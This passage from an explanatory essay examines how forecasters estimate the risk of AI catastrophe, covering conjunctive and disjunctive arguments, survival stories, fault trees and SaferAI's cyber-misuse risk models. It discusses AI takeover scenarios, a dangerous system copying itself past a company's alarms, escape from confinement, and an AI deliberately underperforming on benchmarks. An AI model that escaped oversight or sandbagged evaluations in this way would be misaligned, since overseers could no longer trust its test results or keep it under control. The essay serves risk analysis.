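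If the conditional probabilities are right, splitting a step in two leaves the total unchanged, so a long chain leading to a likely outcome must contain some very high numbers. For an outcome with a true probability of 80%, six equal steps need about 96% each, and 24 need about 99%. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to set these numbers too low. They have learned that events people call 90% likely often happen less than nine times in ten, so they don't dare to write 96%. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more steps.

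Kaufman denies that he was that kind of sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building his model he had set a probability above which he would sign up. He admits that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He suggests catching such mistakes by checking whether estimates are consistent. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance to their country going to war, and also 50% each to war with Russia and war with China, is inconsistent unless they think any war would involve both.

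Carlsmith had also reworded his argument as a list of reasons why things might go well. Soares says this doesn't fix the problem, because any one of the reasons is enough for survival. Someone who hedges by giving each of six reasons a 50% chance will put the chance of survival at 63 in 64, the same answer as before. Soares thinks a better test would make survival depend on several things all happening. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes safety seriously. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

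Carlsmith found the example helpful but did not accept that survival needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. He objects that Soares left out paths to survival, just as critics say Carlsmith left out paths to catastrophe. Hedging can also make a forecast too pessimistic. Harms points out that giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next 100 years implies a 63% chance of disaster.

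Carlsmith also has a simpler explanation for why his total is so much lower than Soares's. He gives more weight to hopeful possibilities, such as slower progress, an easier technical problem and more competent governments. He therefore has real doubts about many steps where Soares is more than 90% confident, and together these doubts lower his total. Soares thinks Carlsmith's method would work only for someone very good at pushing conditional probabilities towards the extremes, and he sees no evidence that Carlsmith has that skill.

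### What Carlsmith's 80% meant

In a 2025 comment on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, Yudkowsky cited Carlsmith's 5% estimate as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He said the estimate included only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build "agentic AI", meaning AI that pursues goals by making and carrying out plans.

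Another commenter replied that this was false, because Carlsmith's 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build capable agents, and he defines such agents more narrowly. Someone might try to build such a system without strong incentives, and companies might build agents that don't meet his whole definition. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

The same commenter still thought Carlsmith had committed the fallacy, because AI could take over even if the incentives to build such systems were weak. On this view, the step is not really required, so multiplying by 80% wrongly removes a fifth of the risk. The commenter would have given the step 90%, or perhaps 95%, leaving the rest for the chance that some other kind of AI will be more competitive by the time people can build these systems.

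A third participant thought even 90% was far too low and offered to bet on it, suggesting that spending more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive. The commenter agreed that people would already pay over $50 billion for a powerful system of this kind, but said the step was about incentives when such systems become feasible. Carlsmith's report gives little indication of what counts as "strong", so the bet would have needed its own definition.

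Yudkowsky said that even other people could now see how unreasonable such estimates were. One participant in the discussion replied that a correct prediction deserves credit if someone recorded it beforehand, but that calling the answer obvious afterwards adds no evidence.

The 80% makes little difference to Carlsmith's total. Raising it to 100% without changing his other numbers would increase the estimate from 5.1% to 6.4%. Even if step 1, the arrival of capable agents by 2070, were also certain, the total would be 9.9%. Most of the gap between 9.9% and Soares's 77% comes from the two steps that Carlsmith put at 40%. One is that safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy, and the other is that humans fail to regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster.

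## The case for counting the ways to fail

Soares had suggested that Carlsmith treat survival, rather than catastrophe, as the outcome that needs several things to go right. Soares did this himself in July 2022, writing as So8res (2022) in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. People kept asking him how he could be so sure that humanity would hit the narrow target of catastrophe, and he answered that survival is the narrow target and catastrophe is the default. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at intellectual work of every kind, is more than 90% likely to bring ruin "in our lifetimes".

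### Three things that must go right

Soares divides the requirements for survival into three groups:

- The world must give someone the chance to use AI well. At least one leading organisation needs a workable plan for preventing disaster with an early AGI, and enough time to carry it out. It probably has to be years ahead of its rivals, or have very cautious rivals. Governments must not get in the way.
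- Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They have to see every lethal problem in time to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The organisation that builds AGI must behave well. Its staff have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and keep the technology from leaking.

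This is a disjunctive argument, because failure in any one group is enough for ruin. Soares doesn't give probabilities for the three successes, but someone could think each is almost as likely as not and still be as pessimistic as he is. If each has a 46% chance, given success in the earlier ones, the chance of survival is about 10%.

The argument depends heavily on whether survival needs all three. Soares admits that good enough technical solutions might make up for poor coordination or a badly run organisation. In *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022), loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares, Alex Lintz calls for a "sufficient combination" of success in research, deployment decisions and coordination between developers. Suppose three requirements are independent and each has a 50% chance of being met. The probability of survival is 12.5% if all three are needed, 50%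 if any two are enough, and 87.5% if one is enough. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky thinks humanity has a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities and research fields working on the problem hardly grow.

### Reaching a safe state

Carlsmith's framing may also hide how much survival requires. One of his reviewers compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions that more or less secure a win. For AI, such a position might be one where the main developers have agreed to slow down and safe AI systems help stop anyone from building dangerous ones. Carlsmith's six steps instead lead readers to ask whether a particular system, or set of systems, will take power, so readers may forget how many developers there could be. If 30 developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance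 that at least one does is 45%.

This reviewer gave the six steps 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. The first and last figures match Carlsmith's, so the sixfold difference between their overall estimates comes entirely from the middle four steps, which concern what people build, what they release, and whether they can contain the damage.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future is too broad, because it also involves the misuse of safe systems, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted the narrower point that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower it. That state also has to last, and a forecast that stops in 2070 can count a world as safe when it has avoided catastrophe only by luck.

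### Lists of paths

Other writers make the disjunctive case by describing different paths to catastrophe. Sotala (2018) complained in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that most discussion followed one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Critics could fairly object that all of this story's many details have to be right.

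Sotala therefore lists alternatives for each part. The AI might not have to escape, because its owners might release it to keep up with competitors, or rely on its advice so heavily that it was in charge in practice. It might not have to be superintelligent if it was good enough at cyberwarfare or biological warfare. Several fairly weak systems might rebel despite poor odds, because each expected its odds to get worse if it waited.

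Alternatives like these should raise a forecaster's probability for a step only if the forecaster had overlooked them. Carlsmith's step 4, for instance, already covers dangerous agents that people deploy for any reason. Sotala also considers a wider outcome than Carlsmith does, counting a disaster that kills ten million people as a catastrophe even if humanity recovers.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every way that AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories. The first covers killing that no one intended. In the paper's example, robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. The other four cover killing intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system. A case that fits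 several categories goes into the earliest one, so no case is counted twice.

Humanity has to prevent all five categories of extinction to survive. Critch and Tsimerman point out that this is a tautology, and they don't estimate the categories' probabilities or add them up. They want to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. Someone could also sort house fires into five categories by cause, all of which a homeowner must avoid, but most houses never burn down.

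Each of their scenarios is also a long chain of steps. In the one about individuals, people get used to committing atrocities in simulated worlds, and some come to want humanity dead and rehearse a global attack until they have fixed every flaw in the plan. Details like these make a scenario easier to picture, and experiments suggest they can also make it seem more likely.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* goes further and proposes estimating the probability of each category of catastrophe and the chance of recovering from it, then combining the results. It concludes that an existential catastrophe is about as likely if humans keep control of AGI as if they lose it. If that is right, a model that covers only loss of control could leave out much of the risk.

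### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways to survive instead. They begin with a two-part argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. The argument can fail in four ways, which the authors call survival stories:

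- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

The authors see a serious difficulty with each one. AI's recent progress, and the money and talent going into it, are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country could gain by continuing to develop AI. AI systems and humans are likely to compete for resources. Oversight has to be almost perfect, because even small risks add up over thousands of years.

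Any one of these stories is enough for survival, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four probabilities of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed. They work through several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability that humanity is destroyed |
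|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For a forecaster who gives every story a probability between 5% and 25%, the paper reports a range of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

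They think the difficulties rule out the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%.

Although the stories are about survival, the calculation is a conjunctive estimate of catastrophe, like Carlsmith's, and it can go wrong in the same ways. For example, the stories may fail together. If alignment has failed because nobody understands how powerful AI systems work, oversight will probably fail too. Lowering the moderate optimist's probability that oversight works from 50% to 20% raises the probability of catastrophe to 10%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulties they raise for alignment and oversight partly overlap.

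Leaving out a way to survive, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all misaligned, in which each stops the others from taking over. This hardly counts as oversight, since humans may not detect or disable anything. Adding a fifth story called "everything else" would complete the list, but nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

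Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, while arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, and that forecasters should use both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Carlsmith's 5% and the strong optimist's 0.01% conflict in this way, although their definitions of catastrophe differ slightly. But the bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them, and the upper bounds in the table range from 0.01% to 66%.

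In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons not to, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will usually be on the list. The comparison favors their method, because people know from experience why guests miss parties but have never seen a society deal with superhuman AI.

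### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Someone who lists many paths to catastrophe and slightly overestimates the probability of each will get a total that is much too high, which is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Ten independent paths give a 40% chance of catastrophe at 5% each but only 18% at 2% each, and few people can reliably tell a 5% risk from a 2% risk.

People rarely do this calculation. They say the case for catastrophe "is disjunctive" and let the listener imagine a high total. This makes the error harder to catch than in Carlsmith's report, where a critic can see all six numbers and change them.

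A long list of requirements for survival can mislead in the same way. Suppose 24 things change between the time when people can still correct an AI system and the time when it is too powerful to correct. If developers have a 95% chance of coping with each change, and the changes are independent, they have only a 29% chance of coping with all of them.

The same reasoning would have implied that nobody could build an AI image generator. Such a program has to draw hands and birds correctly, combine colours pleasingly, and do many other things well. Image generators exist anyway because these abilities are related, and a program that learns to draw one thing well is likely to draw others well too.

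Correlation can also be a reason for pessimism. If a developer noticed each of its first three problems only after something had gone wrong, it will probably miss the fourth as well, and the fourth may be fatal. A developer that saw the first three coming is more likely to catch the next one. Its record on minor problems is therefore better evidence about survival than the number of ways it could fail.

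*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), endorses Soares's view that many paths lead to disaster for every one that leads to a good future. But it concedes that this is not a "knock-down argument", because NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once. A rocket with 1,000 essential parts, each independent and 99.999% reliable, will work about 99% of the time. Engineers achieve this reliability by testing parts and learning from failed launches. MIRI thinks AI will be more like complex new software, which tends to go wrong in dozens of ways that its makers didn't expect.

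It also quotes an argument between Yudkowsky and Aryeh Englander about how uncertainty should affect the estimate. Yudkowsky says that people who don't know much about rockets should expect their rocket to miss its target, so ignorance is no reason for hope. Englander answers that people may also be unsure whether building AI is like launching a rocket at all. He says many other ways of thinking about the problem imply a much lower risk, so anyone who gives them some weight should lower their estimate. Yudkowsky replies that every hard problem attracts optimists who don't see the difficulty, so the existence of optimists is not evidence that a problem is easy. His reply is a reason to examine the optimists' arguments, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

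### Competence as a common cause

The example of two equally likely worlds, which exposed the error in Silver's method, can also be used against pessimists. Suppose survival has six requirements, and humanity meets each with probability 0.9 in a competent world and 0.1 in an incompetent one. Treating the requirements as independent gives a 98.4% chance of doom, but the true figure is 73.4%.

Soares expected this objection and agrees that his requirements are correlated. He thinks humanity's general competence connects them, since a society able to solve one of these problems could probably solve the others. However many more problems he lists, he says, his probability of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about this competence. That holds only if a competent society would solve practically all of them. If a competent society had a 0.9 chance of meeting each of 24 requirements,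 it would survive just 8% of the time, which makes the overall chance of survival 4%.

He acknowledges that he could also be wrong because his whole model is mistaken, or because people avoid the alignment problem, perhaps by learning to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI. These possibilities too set a minimum chance of survival, though he thinks it is low.

So Soares's 90% depends much more on his opinion of humanity than on the number of requirements. In the example with six requirements, doom is more than 90% likely only if the competent world is less than about 19% likely. His evidence that it is so unlikely comes largely from Covid-19, when, by his account, the US federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. Someone who finds Carlsmith's example of the reaction against nuclear power more relevant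 can accept every item on Soares's list and still reject his conclusion.

### Whether a rogue AI would win

In a comment on Soares's essay, the forum user titotal objected that Soares skips a step between failure and ruin by assuming, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. titotal thought such a victory quite unlikely, and added that a misaligned AI might do things people don't want without causing extinction.

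In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc makes a similar criticism of *AI Survival Stories*. Countries have conflicting goals and want power, but that alone is not a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. An AI system might likewise want some power without being willing to do anything to get it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that fear of each other partly restrains countries, and that humans may be unable to deter an AI system far more powerful than they are.

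The missing step could make a large difference. If Soares's requirements have a 90% chance of failing, but a rogue AI would win only 50% of the time, the risk is 45%. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps have a combined probability of 26%, and using that instead of 50% would lower the risk to about 23%.

Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied to titotal that human intelligence is easy to beat. Evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and they can't quickly multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. In 2017 the Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed some 2,500 years of human thinking about the game after playing against itself for about 72 hours. Bensinger called this a strong hint, though not proof, that AI could outdo people in science as well.

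An AI system planning to overthrow humanity could not practise on perfect copies of the real situation, as AlphaGo Zero could with Go. Bensinger's examples suggest that AI will probably greatly outperform people at many tasks, but they don't show whether the first system to rebel would be far enough ahead to win. Even if he is right, that is a reason to give this step a high probability rather than leave it out.

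## The case for fault trees and engineering risk models

Carlsmith lists steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and Soares lists failures that would each be enough. A safety engineer can draw both in one fault tree, joining the steps with AND gates and the failures with OR gates. On Soares's account, failing any one of his three requirements produces a rogue AI, so those failures would feed an OR gate. titotal's objection that the rogue AI still has to defeat humanity would add an AND gate above it. The engineer then decides how each part of the tree fits together, without having to decide whether catastrophe as a whole is conjunctive or disjunctive.

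### Building a tree

An analyst starts from one precisely defined failure, the top event, and asks what would directly cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient on their own. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at basic failures simple enough to estimate directly.

Suppose the top event is a dangerous AI system ending up on computers its developer doesn't control. The numbers here are invented, and those in parts 2 and 3 are conditional on part 1 having happened.

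| Part of the tree | Type | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top event: a dangerous system runs outside the company's control | AND of 1, 2 and 3 | 0.052 |
| 1. The company builds a dangerous system | Basic failure | 0.50 |
| 2. Someone or something tries to move it out | OR of 2a and 2b | 0.37 |
| 2a. The system tries to copy itself | Basic failure | 0.10 |
| 2b. A thief tries to steal it | Basic failure | 0.30 |
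| 3. The company's alarm fails to stop the transfer | OR of 3a and 3b | 0.28 |
| 3a. The detection software misses the transfer | Basic failure | 0.10 |
| 3b. Staff ignore the warning | Basic failure | 0.20 |

The analyst works from the bottom of the tree up. For an OR gate with independent inputs, the analyst uses the rule for independent paths. The chance that neither the system nor a thief makes an attempt is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance of at least one attempt is 0.37. The same method gives 0.28 for the alarm. For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the input probabilities, so the top event has a probability of 0.50 × 0.37 × 0.28, or about 5.2%.

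### Minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event. To find the cut sets, the analyst works down from the top, taking every input of each AND gate and one input of each OR gate, and then discards any combination that contains a smaller one. This tree has four:

- The company builds the system, a thief tries to steal it, and staff ignore the warning (3%).
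- The company builds the system, a thief tries to steal it, and the software misses the transfer (1.5%).
- The company builds the system, it tries to copy itself, and staff ignore the warning (1%).
- The company builds the system, it tries to copy itself, and the software misses the transfer (0.5%).

Each cut set contains only the events that one path requires. The four probabilities add up to 6%, slightly more than the correct 5.2%, because two cut sets can occur together.

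Cut sets are most useful when the same basic failure appears in several places. Suppose the company adds a second alarm with its own team, but both alarms use the same detection software. The minimal cut sets for both alarms failing are that the software misses the transfer, or that both teams ignore the warning. The chance of a double failure is therefore 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.20 × 0.20), or 13.6%. Multiplying the two alarms' individual failure rates of 28% gives only 7.8%, which must be too low because the software alone fails 10% of the time. The second alarm reduces the risk of the top event to 2.5%, not the 1.5% that simple multiplication would give.

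An analyst can also learn from cut sets before estimating anything. If one administrator could switch off the alarms and copy the system, the tree would gain a cut set of only two failures, and the company would know that its alarms offered no protection against that person.

### Event trees and bowties

An event tree runs forwards from an initial event and can end in several outcomes of different severity, while a fault tree traces the causes of only one. In the example, the initial event could be the system's escape, which has a 5.2% probability. Suppose the company has a 60% chance of finding and deleting every copy within a day, and hosting firms have a 50% chance of doing so later if the company fails. The probability is then 3.1% that the system escapes and is deleted within a day, 1% that it escapes and is deleted later, and 1% that it escapes and is never fully deleted.

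Engineers often use a fault tree to estimate the probability that a safeguard in an event tree fails. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale attempt to use both kinds of tree to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right, with the top event in the middle. Analysts who put numbers on a bowtie sometimes take a shortcut by treating each threat as a separate path with its own barriers, multiplying the numbers along each path, and adding the results.

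Suppose six threats could each lead to humans losing control of AI. Each has a 15% chance of arising and faces two barriers, which each fail 40% of the time. Each threat then has a 2.4% chance of causing loss of control, and the six chances add up to 14.4%. Adding them assumes that at most one threat can succeed. If the threats are independent instead, the total is 13.6%, so the assumption makes little difference here.

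Multiplying the two barriers' failure probabilities is far riskier, because it assumes that the barriers fail independently. If one weakness disables both barriers on a path, that path's probability rises from 2.4% to 6%. If all six independent paths have such a weakness, the probability that at least one occurs rises to 31%.

Assuming independence can also make the answer look too certain. Analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each input's range and records the spread of results. If the computer draws every value separately, high draws for some paths cancel out low draws for others. With six equally uncertain paths, the total's spread is then only about 2.4 times that of a single path. If experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about all six paths for the same reason, it should be six times that of a single path. A narrow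 interval may therefore result more from drawing the values separately than from anything known about AI.

The right-hand side of the bowtie can mislead in a similar way. Suppose loss of control has six possible consequences, each with a 36% chance of following and a severity of 8 out of 10. Multiplying each severity by its overall probability and adding the results gives only 2.5, because the overall probabilities include the 86% chance that humans never lose control. If they do lose control, the same sum comes to 17 on a ten-point scale, because it treats consequences that can occur together as mutually exclusive.

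### ASI-PATH

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents ASI-PATH, a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. In its scenario, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself until it becomes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds humans in every respect. The ASI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and then causes a global catastrophe.

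The top gate is an AND gate with two inputs: the superintelligence gains this decisive advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each input is itself an AND gate with three conditions, so six things must all be true:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
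- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

So far this looks like Carlsmith's argument, and a critic could attack it the same way, by looking for a catastrophe that avoids one of the six. The alternatives appear lower in the tree. A seed AI could have a new design, or it could be a software copy of a whole human brain, which would require people to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and simulate it. That puts an AND gate beneath an OR gate beneath another AND gate. Barrett and Baum also add branches for "other" kinds of seed AI and "other" kinds of failure. These make the tree formally complete, but their probabilities are as hard to estimate as that of an "everything else" survival story.

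Anyone drawing a fault tree must choose a gate, such as AND or OR, at every junction, and a wrong gate can matter more than a wrong probability. Barrett and Baum describe the junction for containment in two ways. They first write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if measures to confine the resulting superintelligence fail. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping confinement. If each safeguard independently fails half the time, the chance that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second. The second makes more sense, because in this scenario the AI is dangerous only if it both becomes superintelligent and escapes confinement.

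In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum are unsure how two of the gates work and mark them "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins four safety measures that developers could build into a seed AI, such as giving it safe goals and keeping those goals stable as it improves itself. Any one measure may be enough, so that the AI is unsafe only if all four fail, or the AI may need all four, so that a single failure makes it unsafe. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that the AI is unsafe is 6% in the first case and 94% in the second. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability, so that the final estimate includes the uncertainty about the tree's shape. With equal weights, the two versions average 50%. More careful estimates for the four measures would hardly help someone who didn't know which gate was right.

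Barrett and Baum also attach five interventions to particular parts of the ASI-PATH tree: boards that review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AI systems, and the use of some AI systems to restrain others. They connect the review boards to each type of seed AI separately, because a board might be able to stop a large, dedicated project but not an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. They connect human enhancement only to slow self-improvement, because even enhanced people couldn't keep up with an AI that improved itself very fast.

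The model contains no probabilities. Barrett and Baum thought that many of the inputs were highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They wanted that research done eventually, and hoped the diagram would meanwhile help people see what they were unsure about. The model also leaves out disasters caused by AI that does not improve itself, and it assumes that humans losing control of their future is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that it would be.

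### Adapting reactor methods to AI

Engineers use fault trees as part of probabilistic risk assessment, a wider procedure for finding out what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why the traditional version does not carry over directly to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates, but a neural network has no such parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

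They make three main changes. First, assessors work through a classification of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect, so that they don't assess only the dangers people already talk about. Second, they trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and, as Jackson and colleagues explain, backwards from the harms to the system. Third, to handle uncertainty, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which can span a factor of ten or more, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

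*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. Broad ranges reflect the uncertainty better than precise figures, but multiplying them produces an even broader range. If all three probabilities lie between 1% and 10%, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A range that wide may be enough to tell a serious risk from a negligible one, but not a 5% risk from a 10% one.

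### SaferAI's models

Murray, Barrett and their colleagues, mostly at the research organisation SaferAI, have their own method, which aims for more precise numbers. They define risk as the product of how often a chain of events begins, how likely it is to finish, and how much harm results. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

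The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using historical data where possible.
4. Choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI, that is relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
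6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasoning, then answer again. For each factor they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The simulation picks one expert at a time and draws every factor from that person's ranges. This preserves some of the correlation between factors that separate draws would lose, because when an expert is pessimistic about every factor, all the values drawn together come from pessimistic ranges.

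The models use AND gates, OR gates and CHOICE gates, the last of which cover cases where an attacker can try only one of several methods. Suppose two methods have success rates of 40% and 60%. An attacker who can try both independently succeeds 76% of the time. An attacker who must choose one succeeds at most 60% of the time, and only 50% if the choice is random. An analyst who used an OR gate for every set of alternatives would overstate the risk.

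Deciding how finely to divide a scenario is harder, and Murray and colleagues see drawbacks to both small and large steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, and they make it easier to see which defence would help most. But an expert estimating a large step may allow for methods that nobody would think to list. Experts estimating small steps may also each imagine a different attack, so that the combined figure doesn't match any attack that could really happen. The team therefore stops when dividing further would add more error than it removes. They also leave out steps that an attacker could skip, and steps whose failure an earlier step already covers. These rules are more definite than Carlsmith's "discriminating taste", but they still require a lot of judgement.

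In engineering, a standard way to allow for missed paths is to add a "leak", a small probability that the outcome occurs through a cause outside the model. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, and say they don't claim to have included every path.

### Fifty estimates for one scenario

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, applies the method to cyberattacks. Its nine models cover attacks ranging from simple fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven of them, expected damage was higher when attackers used the best AI systems available around October 2025 than when they used no AI.

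Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, explain them, and revise them after the discussion. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model, simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

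In the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage differed much more, and were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. The human experts also disagreed with one another more about these quantities than about the probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attacks has no upper limit. Even so, anyone looking for the weakest part of this model should probably start with how many people will attack and how much damage they will do, rather than with the chain of steps, which usually gets the attention.

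Writing everything down also exposed some plain mistakes. One human expert estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than the figure given for attackers without it. The simulated experts sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less, even though they had been told it could do everything the weaker one could.

The models are weaker in how they handle conditional probability. The chain rule requires each step's probability to be conditional on all the earlier steps, but the team asked experts to assume only that the previous step had succeeded. They argue that this makes no difference, because an attack fails if any step fails. That is true only if nobody can complete a step without having completed all the earlier ones, and they acknowledge that the steps of real attacks can repeat or come in a different order. In the example of two equally likely worlds,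 where all six steps have a probability of 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other, conditioning each step only on the one before it gives 18.5% for the whole chain, while the correct figure is 26.6%. This is still much closer than the 1.6% that comes from treating the steps as independent. Murray and colleagues also reduce the problem by making every estimate depend on how capable the AI is, which is one of the main things the steps have in common.

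But that solution creates its own common cause, because all nine models rely on benchmark scores. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI can do, or if the AI deliberately performs badly, all nine will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other input if they added it to their models.

### From models to thresholds

AI companies' safety policies contain thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises to add safeguards. Companies define these thresholds differently. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a common minimum from risk models. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm each success causes. The probability of success is a product of conditional probabilities,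 one for each barrier the attacker must get past.

Anterola and colleagues' six-step analysis of biological attacks shows why a simple chain can mislead. An attacker could complete two of the steps by any of several routes, so they put OR gates there. If a step has three independent routes with a 10% chance each, its probability is 27%, but an analyst who considered only one route would put it at 10%. They conclude that simply multiplying six step probabilities gives a lower bound on the risk.

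Anterola and colleagues also argue that AI help with the easier steps, such as finding information, may not raise the overall risk much while the hardest steps remain very unlikely. This is right in that a chain can never be more probable than its least probable step. But doubling the probability of an easy step still doubles that of the whole chain. If the hardest step has a 1% chance and an easier one rises from 50% to 100%, the total rises from 0.5% to 1%. Further help with an easy step makes little difference only when that step is already close to certain. Anterola and colleagues add that AI is starting to weaken the harder barriers too, so they regard any comfort from those barriers as temporary.

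Neither of their proposals for misuse depends on the multiplication. They could not set a threshold for biological attacks because successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record to check estimates against, no single test covers the whole chain, and experts have not yet estimated how much AI helps with the most important steps.

Anterola and colleagues propose that safeguards against cyberattacks should begin when an AI system first completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while earlier systems never had. Anterola and colleagues say this threshold would stand even if all their estimates of harm changed. They didn't want it to depend on one lucky run, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type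 of interval they chose, a single success always meets that requirement.

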